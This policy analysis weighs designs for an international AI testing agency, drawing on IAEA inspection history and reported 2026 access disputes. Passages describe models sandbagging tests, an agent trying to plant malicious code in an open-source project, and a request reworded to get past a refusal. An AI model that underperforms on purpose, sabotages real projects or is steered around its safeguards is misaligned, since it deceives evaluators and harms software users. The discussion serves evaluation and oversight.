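The two results don't confirm each other either. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, perhaps because one institute had better tools, ten attempts each would detect the difference only about one time in eight. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each institute would need about 42 attempts by the usual formula, or close to 50 with Fisher's test. For a single network, 42 attempts would cost each institute $840 at $20 a run, or $42,000 at $1,000 a run, which long tasks could reach.

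Smaller differences take far more attempts to detect. Telling a 30% success rate from a 40% one takes about 356 attempts on each side. The agency should decide in advance which differences would matter to a treaty decision and plan enough attempts to detect them. For a dangerous capability, 30% and 40% probably lead to the same decision, because an attacker can try again.

### Why a low score is hard to certify

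Two institutes can also agree and both be wrong. If each gets no successes in 42 attempts, no statistical test will find a conflict, but the agency can't tell from those results whether the model lacks the ability or the institutes elicited it poorly.

A model that underperforms on purpose can also produce a misleadingly low score. It might do this if its training had rewarded low scores on certain tests, or if it had learned to behave differently when it recognised a test. Giving the model more attempts doesn't help much, because it can fail all of them. This problem doesn't arise in soil testing. If a laboratory has shown that it can find a nerve agent at one part per million, a clean result means the soil almost certainly contains less than that.

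High scores are much easier to defend than low ones. Once somebody has read the transcript and ruled out cheating or a faulty test, one real break-in shows that the model can do it. A government that disputes the score then has to explain the break-in recorded in the log. A low score has no single event to check, and the developer's home government will usually welcome it.

Proficiency tests can narrow this gap. The agency could include reference models whose abilities take unusual effort to elicit, or models trained to underperform, and see which institutes find what those models can do. Passing shows only that an institute can find abilities the agency knew how to hide, in models weaker than the newest ones. The next frontier model might need an elicitation method that nobody has thought of yet.

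When the agency reports a low score, it should state the number of failed attempts, which institutes ran the test, how they did on the latest reference models and how much they spent on elicitation. If a treaty requires the agency to call a model "incapable" instead, the first such model found to have the capability will damage the credibility of every other result the agency has published.

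## Can one government cut off the agency's access to models?

A government can cut off access to the models of any developer it has power over, and in 2026 the United States used this power against its allies. UK AISI is the best-funded government institute of its kind, but in September it could not test a new Anthropic model before release. The White House had reportedly asked two American developers to withhold new models from the institute. Access seems to have returned within weeks, but UK AISI still has no legal right to it. An international agency that relied on developers' goodwill would be in the same position.

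### From the June directive to the September request

The United States had already cut off foreigners' access to two American models. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, according to *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026), an appeal to the Australian government. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers. The government had learned of a way around the models' safeguards, but it may have overreacted. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic asked to assess the research on this workaround, said that when Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems, the researchers asked it to fix the code instead. She and other security leaders called on the government to lift the controls, according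 to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

After that the government mostly made requests. Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. By August the government was also approving the partner lists for both companies' restricted programmes, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, although the White House described participation as voluntary.

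On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations. This excluded UK AISI, which according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, was the only non-American tester of the original Mythos in the spring. The Financial Times first reported the exclusion, and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had the model, and that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

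On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was its policy for "every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Some later coverage, including LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, called it a ban, but Politico and Bloomberg described a request. A company that had been subject to the June directive might not have seen much difference between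 the two.

It is still uncertain whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of this request. When it launched the model, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible, which suggests the government had a say in who got access. In early September some British officials already suspected American pressure but could not confirm it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times story. OpenAI's decision to share Astra fits the stated policy only if American testers had finished testing it first, which is possible.

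### What the Telegraph reported and what others confirmed

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed course after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The newspaper said UK AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters' questions about the report (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

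The next day, Narayan said publicly that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. This is weak confirmation, because the reported American request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and he named no model from either company. He also did not say whether the institute had tested Mythos 5.1.

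| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release | De Zoete's letter to the committee |
| The White House asked developers to withhold models | Politico's unnamed sources and a British official |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Inference from the timing and Anthropic's launch announcement |
| The White House reversed the request after Narayan's lobbying | The Telegraph |
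| UK AISI was testing new models by 12 October | Narayan's public statement |

The best evidence that access to OpenAI's models has returned came on 1 December, when UK AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168, but does not say whether the testing came before the model's release. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the results to warn organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, which a country without access could not have done on its own evidence.

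Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that access returned after 17 days, counting from Politico's report. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, the gap was at least 40 days, and Anthropic launched another major model, Opus 5.5, in that time.

### Staff and money do not give a right of access

UK AISI already has more staff and money than the worked budget would give the agency's own laboratory, and neither helped it with access to Mythos 5.1. A laboratory would address a shortage of testing capacity, but it would not give the agency a right to see models.

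Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain would need new legislation to compel developers to share models. Until September, good relations had seemed enough. CEPA reported that Herbie Bradley, a former adviser to the institute, had described its partnership with the US government as "very robust" because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. An agency with Chinese and Russian members would start with much less goodwill in Washington.

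Relying on goodwill also makes evaluators less independent while they still have access. Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that an institute that criticises a developer too forcefully could put future cooperation at risk.

### The four designs under the same restrictions

The table applies both restrictions to the agency, on the assumption that the September request covered the agency as well as UK AISI. It includes only closed American models.

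| Design | June directive | September request |
|---|---|---|
| In-house laboratory | Loses access, except perhaps for American staff | Waits until American testers finish |
| Secondment | Loses access, except perhaps for American staff on loan | Waits until American testers finish |
| Accredited evaluators | American firms might keep access, but not for their foreign staff | American firms could keep access; British ones would wait |
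| Federated network | Only the American institute might keep access | The American institute keeps access |

Moving the agency's laboratory to San Francisco would not have helped in June, because the directive also covered foreigners inside the United States. An American evaluator seconded to the agency might have kept her access to the models, but she probably could not have shown the transcripts to a Brazilian colleague.

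The network would have done worse in practice than the table suggests. CAISI could have tested Mythos 5.1, but the June ban on its publications would probably have prevented the other members from seeing the result. UK AISI could still have supplied its results on Astra, so the network would have kept part of its coverage.

Accredited evaluators would have had the best chance of continuing to work through September, because Anthropic let some American organisations use the model. A non-profit in California with a contract to report directly to the agency could have tested it, unless the US government objected to the report leaving the country. But the agency would have depended on Americans for its findings about American models, which China would probably reject.

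Under any of the four designs, the agency could still have tested models with published weights. According to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, UK AISI's work suggests that these models trail the leading ones by four to six months, so open models with Astra's hacking skills are likely during 2027. By testing open models, the agency could estimate what a closed model had been able to do some months earlier. That would help defenders but come too late to inform the decision about releasing the closed model.

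### Institutes change with their governments

An institute with access may still stop doing the tests the agency needs, because a new government can change its job. Britain's institute has served under three prime ministers in three years. Under Rishi Sunak, it looked at societal harms as well as security, including whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in emergency services, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government moved it to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*). Being closer to the prime minister may give the institute more influence but less political independence.

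In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI and, according to Wählisch, gave more weight in its mission to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) concludes that the US and British institutes now focus only on security risks. That is too strong for the British institute, AISI, which in June 2026 published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask.

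CAISI kept testing models under its new mission. By May 2026 it had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The United States has done much less testing with other countries, and its part in the International Network's joint exercises shrank after the 2024 pilot. It did not withdraw from any commitment by doing less, because it is still a member of the network and membership never obliged anyone to take part in a test. An agency that wanted to rely on CAISI would need a binding obligation, with a notice period long enough for another institute to take over its tests.

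Germany can settle such questions at the start. In June 2026 its National Security Council decided to create an AI security institute. Wählisch reports that Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants the institute to study only the threats from frontier models, while researchers at a national AI centre want it to cover privacy, employment and healthcare as well. The government has not yet decided who must act when the institute finds a serious risk. The narrower mandate would give the agency another laboratory for cyber and biological tests, while the broader one would give the same staff much more to do and less time for the agency's work.

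### Who would agree to a right of access?

The United States matters most because most leading developers are American. In September, President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. He has softened a little since. On 9 October his AI task force said developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times.

November's elections will not change this quickly. Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67, so even if every Democrat voted for it, they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A treaty also needs two-thirds of the Senate and a president willing to ratify it. Congress could more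 easily give CAISI a legal right of access, perhaps as part of a bill that has to pass, but that would not directly help an international agency.

American officials' stated objection was narrower than Trump's. They wanted to see models first and protect American systems before foreigners got access. A treaty could accommodate this by giving the home government early access for a fixed period. In June Trump signed an order for a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. If the agency got access for the last 14 of those days, American testers would still have the model to themselves for the first 16.

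Britain is the most willing of the larger countries. Burnham has promised to make AI the main focus of its G20 presidency in 2027 and wants Britain to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, according to LBC. Countries would find it easier to agree on principles than on access. Narayan did not present October's settlement as permanent. Britain also planned to work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). These countries could share staff and tests, but that would not have given them access to Mythos 5.1.

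According to Minval Politika, the European Commission responded to the June controls by warning that such measures should not discriminate against partners. French and German officials want Europe to rely as little as possible on American models, partly because Washington has shown that it will cut foreigners off, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. That aim could lead Europe to support an agency, or to spend money on its own models instead.

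China has its own institute but does not belong to the International Network, and it has put its diplomatic effort into WAICO, which does no testing. It would probably not open its models to an agency unless American developers had to do the same. Russia is a founding member of WAICO. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian Foreign Ministry's diplomatic academy, told Lenta.ru that verifying a comprehensive ban was practically impossible because the most advanced work is secret and the technology spreads quickly to many users. He was not speaking for the government. His argument is strong against trying to control every copy of a model, but weaker against testing ten closed models from known developers.

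Most UN members have no institute, and they would gain the most from a right of access because they cannot test these models themselves. They have little to offer developers in return except their markets and their votes at the UN.

### Three remedies

A treaty right of access is the only remedy that deals with the September problem directly. It would need to bind governments as well as developers, so that no member could ask a company to hold a model back beyond the agreed head start. It should also cover models that developers use only internally or release to a few partners. In return, the agency would have to show that it could contain what it tested. A government that wanted to delay access would cite failures like one that Wählisch recounts from July 2026, when an agent in a UK AISI test tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project after staff had given it internet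 access and had not actively monitored it.

Even a treaty cannot force a determined state to comply. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. Everyone could see those actions, whereas the American request in 2026 did not become public until more than three weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

Making access a condition of market entry would require fewer governments to agree. The EU, which can already demand access to evaluate models under its AI Act, could refuse to let a developer sell a model in Europe until the agency had tested it. Countries without an institute could adopt the same rule and rely on the agency's report. A developer that wanted customers in those markets would have a reason to lobby its own government for permission to give the agency access. The rule would not have secured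 access to Mythos 5.1, though, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations. And if the US government forbade a developer to comply, the EU would have to drop the rule or go without the model.

Laboratories in several host states would protect the agency if one host cut off visas, electricity or money. They would not protect its access to a model if every site reached that model through the same servers in California. A site in the United States and another in China would be more useful than several in neutral countries, provided that the host agreements exempted the agency's foreign staff from measures like the June directive. Washington and Beijing would each have to admit the other's nationals to such a site, so this arrangement would be nearly as hard to negotiate as the treaty.

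The agency should therefore seek the treaty right and use market rules to put pressure on countries that stay out. Before either exists, it could ask developers to promise in their voluntary agreements to report any government request to withhold a model. It could then publish a list of the leading models it has been unable to test, with the reason for each.

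## Which tests must the agency run itself, and which can it hand over?

Even with a treaty right to see every model, an agency with a few dozen evaluators would have to leave most of the testing to others. Since the early 1970s, the IAEA has followed a written rule for dividing similar work with the countries it inspects. Its model agreement for countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (INFCIRC/153) requires each country to keep accounts of its nuclear material. Under paragraph 7, the IAEA must be able to verify those accounts, and its checks must include "independent measurements and observations".

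Paragraph 31 adds that the IAEA must make full use of the country's own accounting and avoid unnecessary duplication. It does this by sampling at random and concentrating on the stages at which material could readily be made into a weapon. If it can't verify that nothing has gone missing, its board can report this to member states and the UN. An AI treaty should include the same reporting power. A developer that blocked a re-test would then face a formal finding without the agency first having to prove that the model was dangerous.

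Independent measurements can reveal that a country's declaration is wrong. In the early 1990s, swipes from glove boxes in North Korea (sealed cabinets for handling dangerous material) did not match what the country had declared, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. But inspectors can measure only what they have access to. The IAEA used to look for undeclared material only at declared sites, a flaw that Iraq's secret programme exposed in 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. The AI equivalent is a model that a developer has trained and not reported. Re-testing reported models would not reveal it, so the agency would need other means, such as inspecting data centres.

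### Bookkeepers and accountants

The IAEA has shared inspections longest with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which has had its own inspectors since soon after its founding in 1958. Critics objected at once that this was self-inspection, according to a case study by ODI, a London think tank. The IAEA did not apply safeguards in Western Europe until 1978, and the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe refused international inspectors in return.

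The dispute over IAEA inspection in Euratom countries held up the Non-Proliferation Treaty for years. *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006) is a first-hand account by the man who led the American side in the informal talks that produced a compromise. West Germany and Italy didn't want IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet. The Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspection in every Euratom country except France. In 1966 the United States gave up for a while and submitted a draft treaty with no inspection article.

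An official at the US arms control agency suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a company's own bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants, who check the books from time to time. Neither the American nor the Soviet delegation had authority to agree to this, so each reported the joint text to its capital as the other's draft. The final treaty lets countries make safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States" and doesn't mention Euratom. Euratom's members, apart from France, signed in 1968 and 1969 but refused to ratify until they had negotiated inspection standards they liked.

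The compromise put two sets of inspectors in the same plants. At some, IAEA staff watched Euratom staff work, and at others the two worked as a joint team. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, two IAEA managers, write in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries in 1990. They assume that Euratom took at least as many, and estimate that half the total would have been enough. The two organisations were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

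In April 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on a New Partnership Approach. They would use the same instruments and share laboratories, and one inspector, subject to quality checks, would do each job that two had done before. The IAEA would still draw its own conclusions. Its head, Hans Blix, told his board that members would accept a genuine partnership but not "a delegation of our safeguards tasks". At one German fuel plant, IAEA inspection fell from 450 person-days a year to 65. Across the Euratom countries it fell from about 3,000 to 1,200, partly because two large facilities closed.

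IAEA and Euratom inspectors could stand in for each other because cameras and seals, with devices to reveal tampering, recorded what happened between visits, and both organisations reviewed the recordings together. AI testing could work similarly. One institute would run the test on software that sends every log to the agency as it is written, and the agency would read the logs and reach its own conclusion. But Euratom had more than 30 years' experience and its own laboratories, while the oldest national AI institutes date from 2023, so the agency would have to check them more often at first.

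### How much re-testing deters bad work?

INFCIRC/153 lists deterrence "by the risk of early detection" among the aims of safeguards. To see how large that risk would be for an AI institute, suppose that institutes send the agency 40 reports a quarter, roughly the number of evaluations in the worked budget. Suppose also that four are unsound, because an institute put too little effort into elicitation or slanted the result. The agency picks eight reports at random and repeats their tests.

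It misses all four unsound reports only if all eight of its picks come from the 36 sound ones. The chance of that is C(36,8)/C(40,8), or 39%, where C(n,8) is the number of ways to choose 8 reports from n. The chance of picking at least one unsound report is therefore 61%. The table gives the results for other numbers.

| Re-tests, out of 40 reports | 1 unsound | 2 unsound | 4 unsound | 8 unsound |
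|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 19% | 36% | 61% |
| 8 | 20% | 36% | 61% | 86% |
| 16 | 40% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

The agency would have to repeat the tests behind 21 reports, more than half of the total, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of four unsound ones. It would then be duplicating the institutes' work, as the IAEA duplicated Euratom's.

All these figures assume that a re-test always exposes the fault, which is too optimistic for AI. If an institute missed an ability because it is hard to elicit, the agency's testers may miss it too. If a re-test exposes the fault only half the time, eight re-tests have a 35% chance of catching at least one of the four unsound reports. Sixteen such re-tests have a 60% chance, about the same as eight perfect ones. Doubling the chance that each re-test exposes a fault therefore helps about as much as doubling the number of re-tests, and it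 may be easier for a small team.

An institute tempted to slant a single report faces a one-in-five chance of a re-test, rather than 61%. On a crude calculation, that deters it only if getting caught would hurt it more than four times as much as getting away with it would help. If re-tests detect slanting only half the time, the harm has to be more than nine times the gain. Suspension from the system might hurt an institute that much, but a government that wants to protect its leading company may still think slanting is worth the risk. Habitual slanting is easier to catch. If an institute slants one report every quarter, the agency has a 67% chance of re-testing at least one of them within five quarters.

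The agency can improve its odds of catching an unsound report without more staff by concentrating its re-tests on the most capable models, as the IAEA concentrates its inspections on weapons-usable material. Suppose that 20 of the 40 reports concern these models, and that all four unsound reports are among them. If the agency draws its eight re-tests from those 20, the chance of catching at least one unsound report rises to 90%. It should favour reports of low scores, since these are the hardest to verify. It should still pick one or two of the other 20 reports, or institutes will learn that those are never checked.

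Eight re-tests a quarter would cost about $570,000 a year in compute at $17,700 each. They would also keep ten specialists busy, assuming the workload in the worked budget.

### Sorting the tests

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, discuss who should write tests. This is a slightly different question from who should run them, but they say the two are hard to separate because interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was built. They first identify who is capable, based on expertise, security clearance, model access and money, and then prefer whoever among them would be quickest and independent enough. If the best-placed developer has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body could detect a bad test. The 15 authors include people from UK AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio, which all develop evaluations,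 and not all of the authors endorse every point.

**Tests that need classified knowledge.** For example, they assign government institutes the test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon, because it may need classified information and deep access to the model. An international agency would therefore have to hand over the test on which a mistake would be worst.

Under INFCIRC/153, when a country considers a nuclear plant's design particularly sensitive, the IAEA examines it on the country's premises, and the country must keep it available for later examination. The AI agency's evaluators could likewise read the questions and transcripts inside the institute's building and leave without copies. The host might veto individual evaluators, as countries can with IAEA inspectors, but repeated refusals of inspectors go to the IAEA's board.

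The agency could also run some biological tests itself. Thurnherr and colleagues stress that much of this work needs no clearance, such as testing how well a model helps with problems in laboratory methods. If a model did very well on the agency's open test but an institute reported that it had failed the classified one, the agency would know to investigate the discrepancy.

**Trials with human volunteers.** Thurnherr and colleagues would pay several outside groups to test how much a model helps people with unclassified biology, and perhaps oblige developers to write tests too. They expect this to be fairly cheap. That may be true if volunteers only answer questions at a desk, but hardly if they do laboratory work. Few governments ask for such trials. Schwab and colleagues found this kind of testing in only two documents in their sample, the EU's code of practice and a 2024 UK AISI paper.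 The agency can't count on national rules to produce the evidence, so it should commission and pay for one or two trials a year.

**Long-running agent tests.** At $1,000 a run, the 885-run cyber evaluation would cost $885,000, and the agency should not pay to repeat all of it. A well-funded institute could run the full test, or the developer could run it on its own machines with the agency's tasks. The agency would then repeat only part of it, such as 59 attempts on one network with one set-up, which would cost $59,000. It should choose that part only after it has received all the logs, so that the tester can't prepare for it.

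Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a similar check on declared computing jobs. A verifier would partly re-run the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". When checking tests of AI agents, the agency would have to compare success rates rather than single runs, and should spend much of its effort reading the original transcripts.

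**Language and regional tests** are the easiest to hand over. Adan and colleagues record that Japan translated the dataset into ten languages for the joint exercise of February 2025. A laboratory of 70 people could never keep that range of speakers on staff. A second institute would have to make the independent measurement, since the agency couldn't judge the answers itself. But if a model refuses to give weapons advice in English and gives it in Kiswahili, the agency should repeat the test with a translator, because anyone with translation software can exploit that.

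The agency should run quick repeat checks itself, because everything else depends on them. Scher and Thiergart list three difficulties in verifying another country's evaluations: making sure the tester has the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having tests that work. To confirm that the model is the right one, they suggest running it in a protected area of the chip and checking that its weights and code match those in use. In 2024 they doubted that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. Until chips are shown to do so, the agency can instead run a short standard test at an unannounced time. This takes a few days, needs only ordinary access and would reveal many attempts to swap in a different model, though not a careful one.

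The agency also needs to run a test itself when two institutes still disagree after comparing logs, or when the developer's home government rejects a result. In both cases members will want a finding from a body that works for all of them.

### Three mixtures

All three mixtures start from a core of 30 people. Ten would do the re-tests, eight would build the reference models for proficiency tests, and five would run the agency's first-hand tests. Four engineers and three managers would support them. At the rates in the worked budget, and with the same secure building, the core would cost about $19 million a year, half as much as the full laboratory.

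**A small core with a network.** National institutes run most of the tests and the core checks them. This is the closest to what the IAEA does, and it looks cheap because national budgets carry most of the cost. In the worked budget, each evaluation costs about $178,000 once the testers' salaries are included, so 144 of them cost about $26 million. Adding the core brings the total to $45 million, which is more than the $37 million laboratory, since somebody is now checking the work. (Nobody checks the work of the full laboratory, and its critics would soon point that out.)

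The network also brings back the access problem. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with leading developers might test the most critical models for the others. That would be efficient, but it would make the American institute the main tester of American models, and in 2026 the US government stopped that institute from publishing.

**With a small core and accredited evaluators**, the agency would pay the $26 million itself, perhaps from a levy on developers, and its total budget would be about $45 million. In return, it would choose the evaluators and could drop them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that developers hold most of the data and logs evaluators need, so this mixture needs the treaty right of access as much as the others do. Accreditation also has support outside rich countries.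 Draft bills in Kenya and Nigeria would each have a regulator accredit AI auditors, according to Schwab and colleagues, and those auditors could eventually join the agency's list.

**A full laboratory built in stages.** The agency would begin with the core and a network and add its own teams over time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he posted online in 2025, proposes growing an agency out of the national institutes in five phases:

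1. The institutes evaluate the GPT-5 generation of models.
2. They build structures for sharing data and testing together, and perhaps specialise, with one working on how models function internally and another on biology.
3. Governments agree on common safeguards at the AI summits.
4. Monitoring begins, with comparisons between companies' publications, the rules and independent findings.
5. Inspectors try out audits of data centres.

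Belfield is encouraged that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The agency he proposes would set standards and monitor compliance, and its inspectors might eventually run tests inside data centres, but he doesn't include a laboratory. An agency that wanted a laboratory could add one at the fourth phase, when it first needs something to compare other people's findings with.

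UK AISI has evaluated leading models, but the International Network's joint exercises have lapsed. The main incentive Belfield proposes for joining is access to advanced chips, which countries without a certified system of AI oversight could not import. That would be a strong incentive for Brazil or India, but it would do nothing to persuade the United States, which controls much of the supply, and China has been learning to live with export controls for years.

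Members might also refuse to fund the later stages, as they refused the IAEA's last budget increase. The treaty could reduce this risk by setting in advance what would trigger each stage. For example, the agency could add a ten-person team in any area where re-tests found more than 10% of a year's reports unsound, or where a government had denied it access to a model for more than 60 days. Staffing each team would cost about $4 million a year.

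### Comparing the designs

The next table rates the four designs and the three mixtures from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). The ratings assume that the agency is already running and that the laboratory built in stages has reached full size. They are judgements based on the cases in earlier sections, and many could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

| Design | Cost | Independence | Speed | Political feasibility |
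|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house laboratory | 2: $37 million a year, with compute rising | 5: its own staff run and sign every test | 3: no outside contracts, but room for only two models a month | 2: members must fund it fully from the start |
| Secondment | 4: governments pay the salaries | 2: evaluators go home to their governments | 3: quick with a roster, but governments can recall people | 2: poorer countries objected at the UN, and rivals would fear spying |
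| Accredited evaluators | 3: about $26 million, which a levy could cover | 3: better if the agency pays, but nobody repeats their tests | 4: some already work inside developers | 2: nearly all are American or British |
| Federated network | 4: national budgets pay | 2: each institute answers to its government | 2: joint tests have taken months | 4: it exists, and states keep control |
| Core with network | 3: $19 million plus national budgets | 4: the agency re-tests, but most testers are government staff | 3: the core can take urgent cases | 4: states keep most of the work |
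| Core with accredited evaluators | 2: about $45 million | 4: the agency picks, pays and re-tests | 4: as for accredited evaluators | 3: an international core checks American and British firms |
| Laboratory in stages | 2: rises from $19 million to $37 million | 5: as for the in-house laboratory | 3: as for the in-house laboratory | 3: members agree to a small start |

Adding up the ratings gives the order in the first column of figures below. The other two columns count speed or independence three times.

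| Design | Equal weights | Speed counts three times | Independence counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core with network | 14 | 20 | 22 |
| Core with accredited evaluators | 13 | 21 | 21 |
| Laboratory in stages | 13 | 19 | 23 |
| In-house laboratory | 12 | 18 | 22 |
| Accredited evaluators | 12 | 20 | 18 |
| Federated network | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Secondment | 11 | 17 | 15 |

The core with a network ranks first when all four criteria count equally. If speed counts double, it ties with the core with accredited evaluators, and if speed counts for more than that, it ranks below it. If independence counts double, it ties with the laboratory in stages, and with any more weight on independence it ranks below that option. The federated network alone scores poorly when either speed or independence counts for more than the other criteria. Adding a core of 30 people to it is the largest single improvement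 in the table.

The core with a network leads by only one point. If two or three governments told their institutes what to report, or stopped them from reporting, its independence rating would fall to 3 and all three mixtures would tie at 13. Parties would also weight the criteria differently. Countries without an institute would probably care most about independence, because they would have to take the results on trust, while a developer waiting to release a model would care most about speed.

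Adding up points also hides vetoes. A design that scores 2 for political feasibility can recover the points elsewhere in the table, even if the US or Chinese government would refuse to let the agency test its companies' models, which no other score can make up for. Before comparing totals, the agency's founders should ask both governments which designs they would reject outright and remove those.
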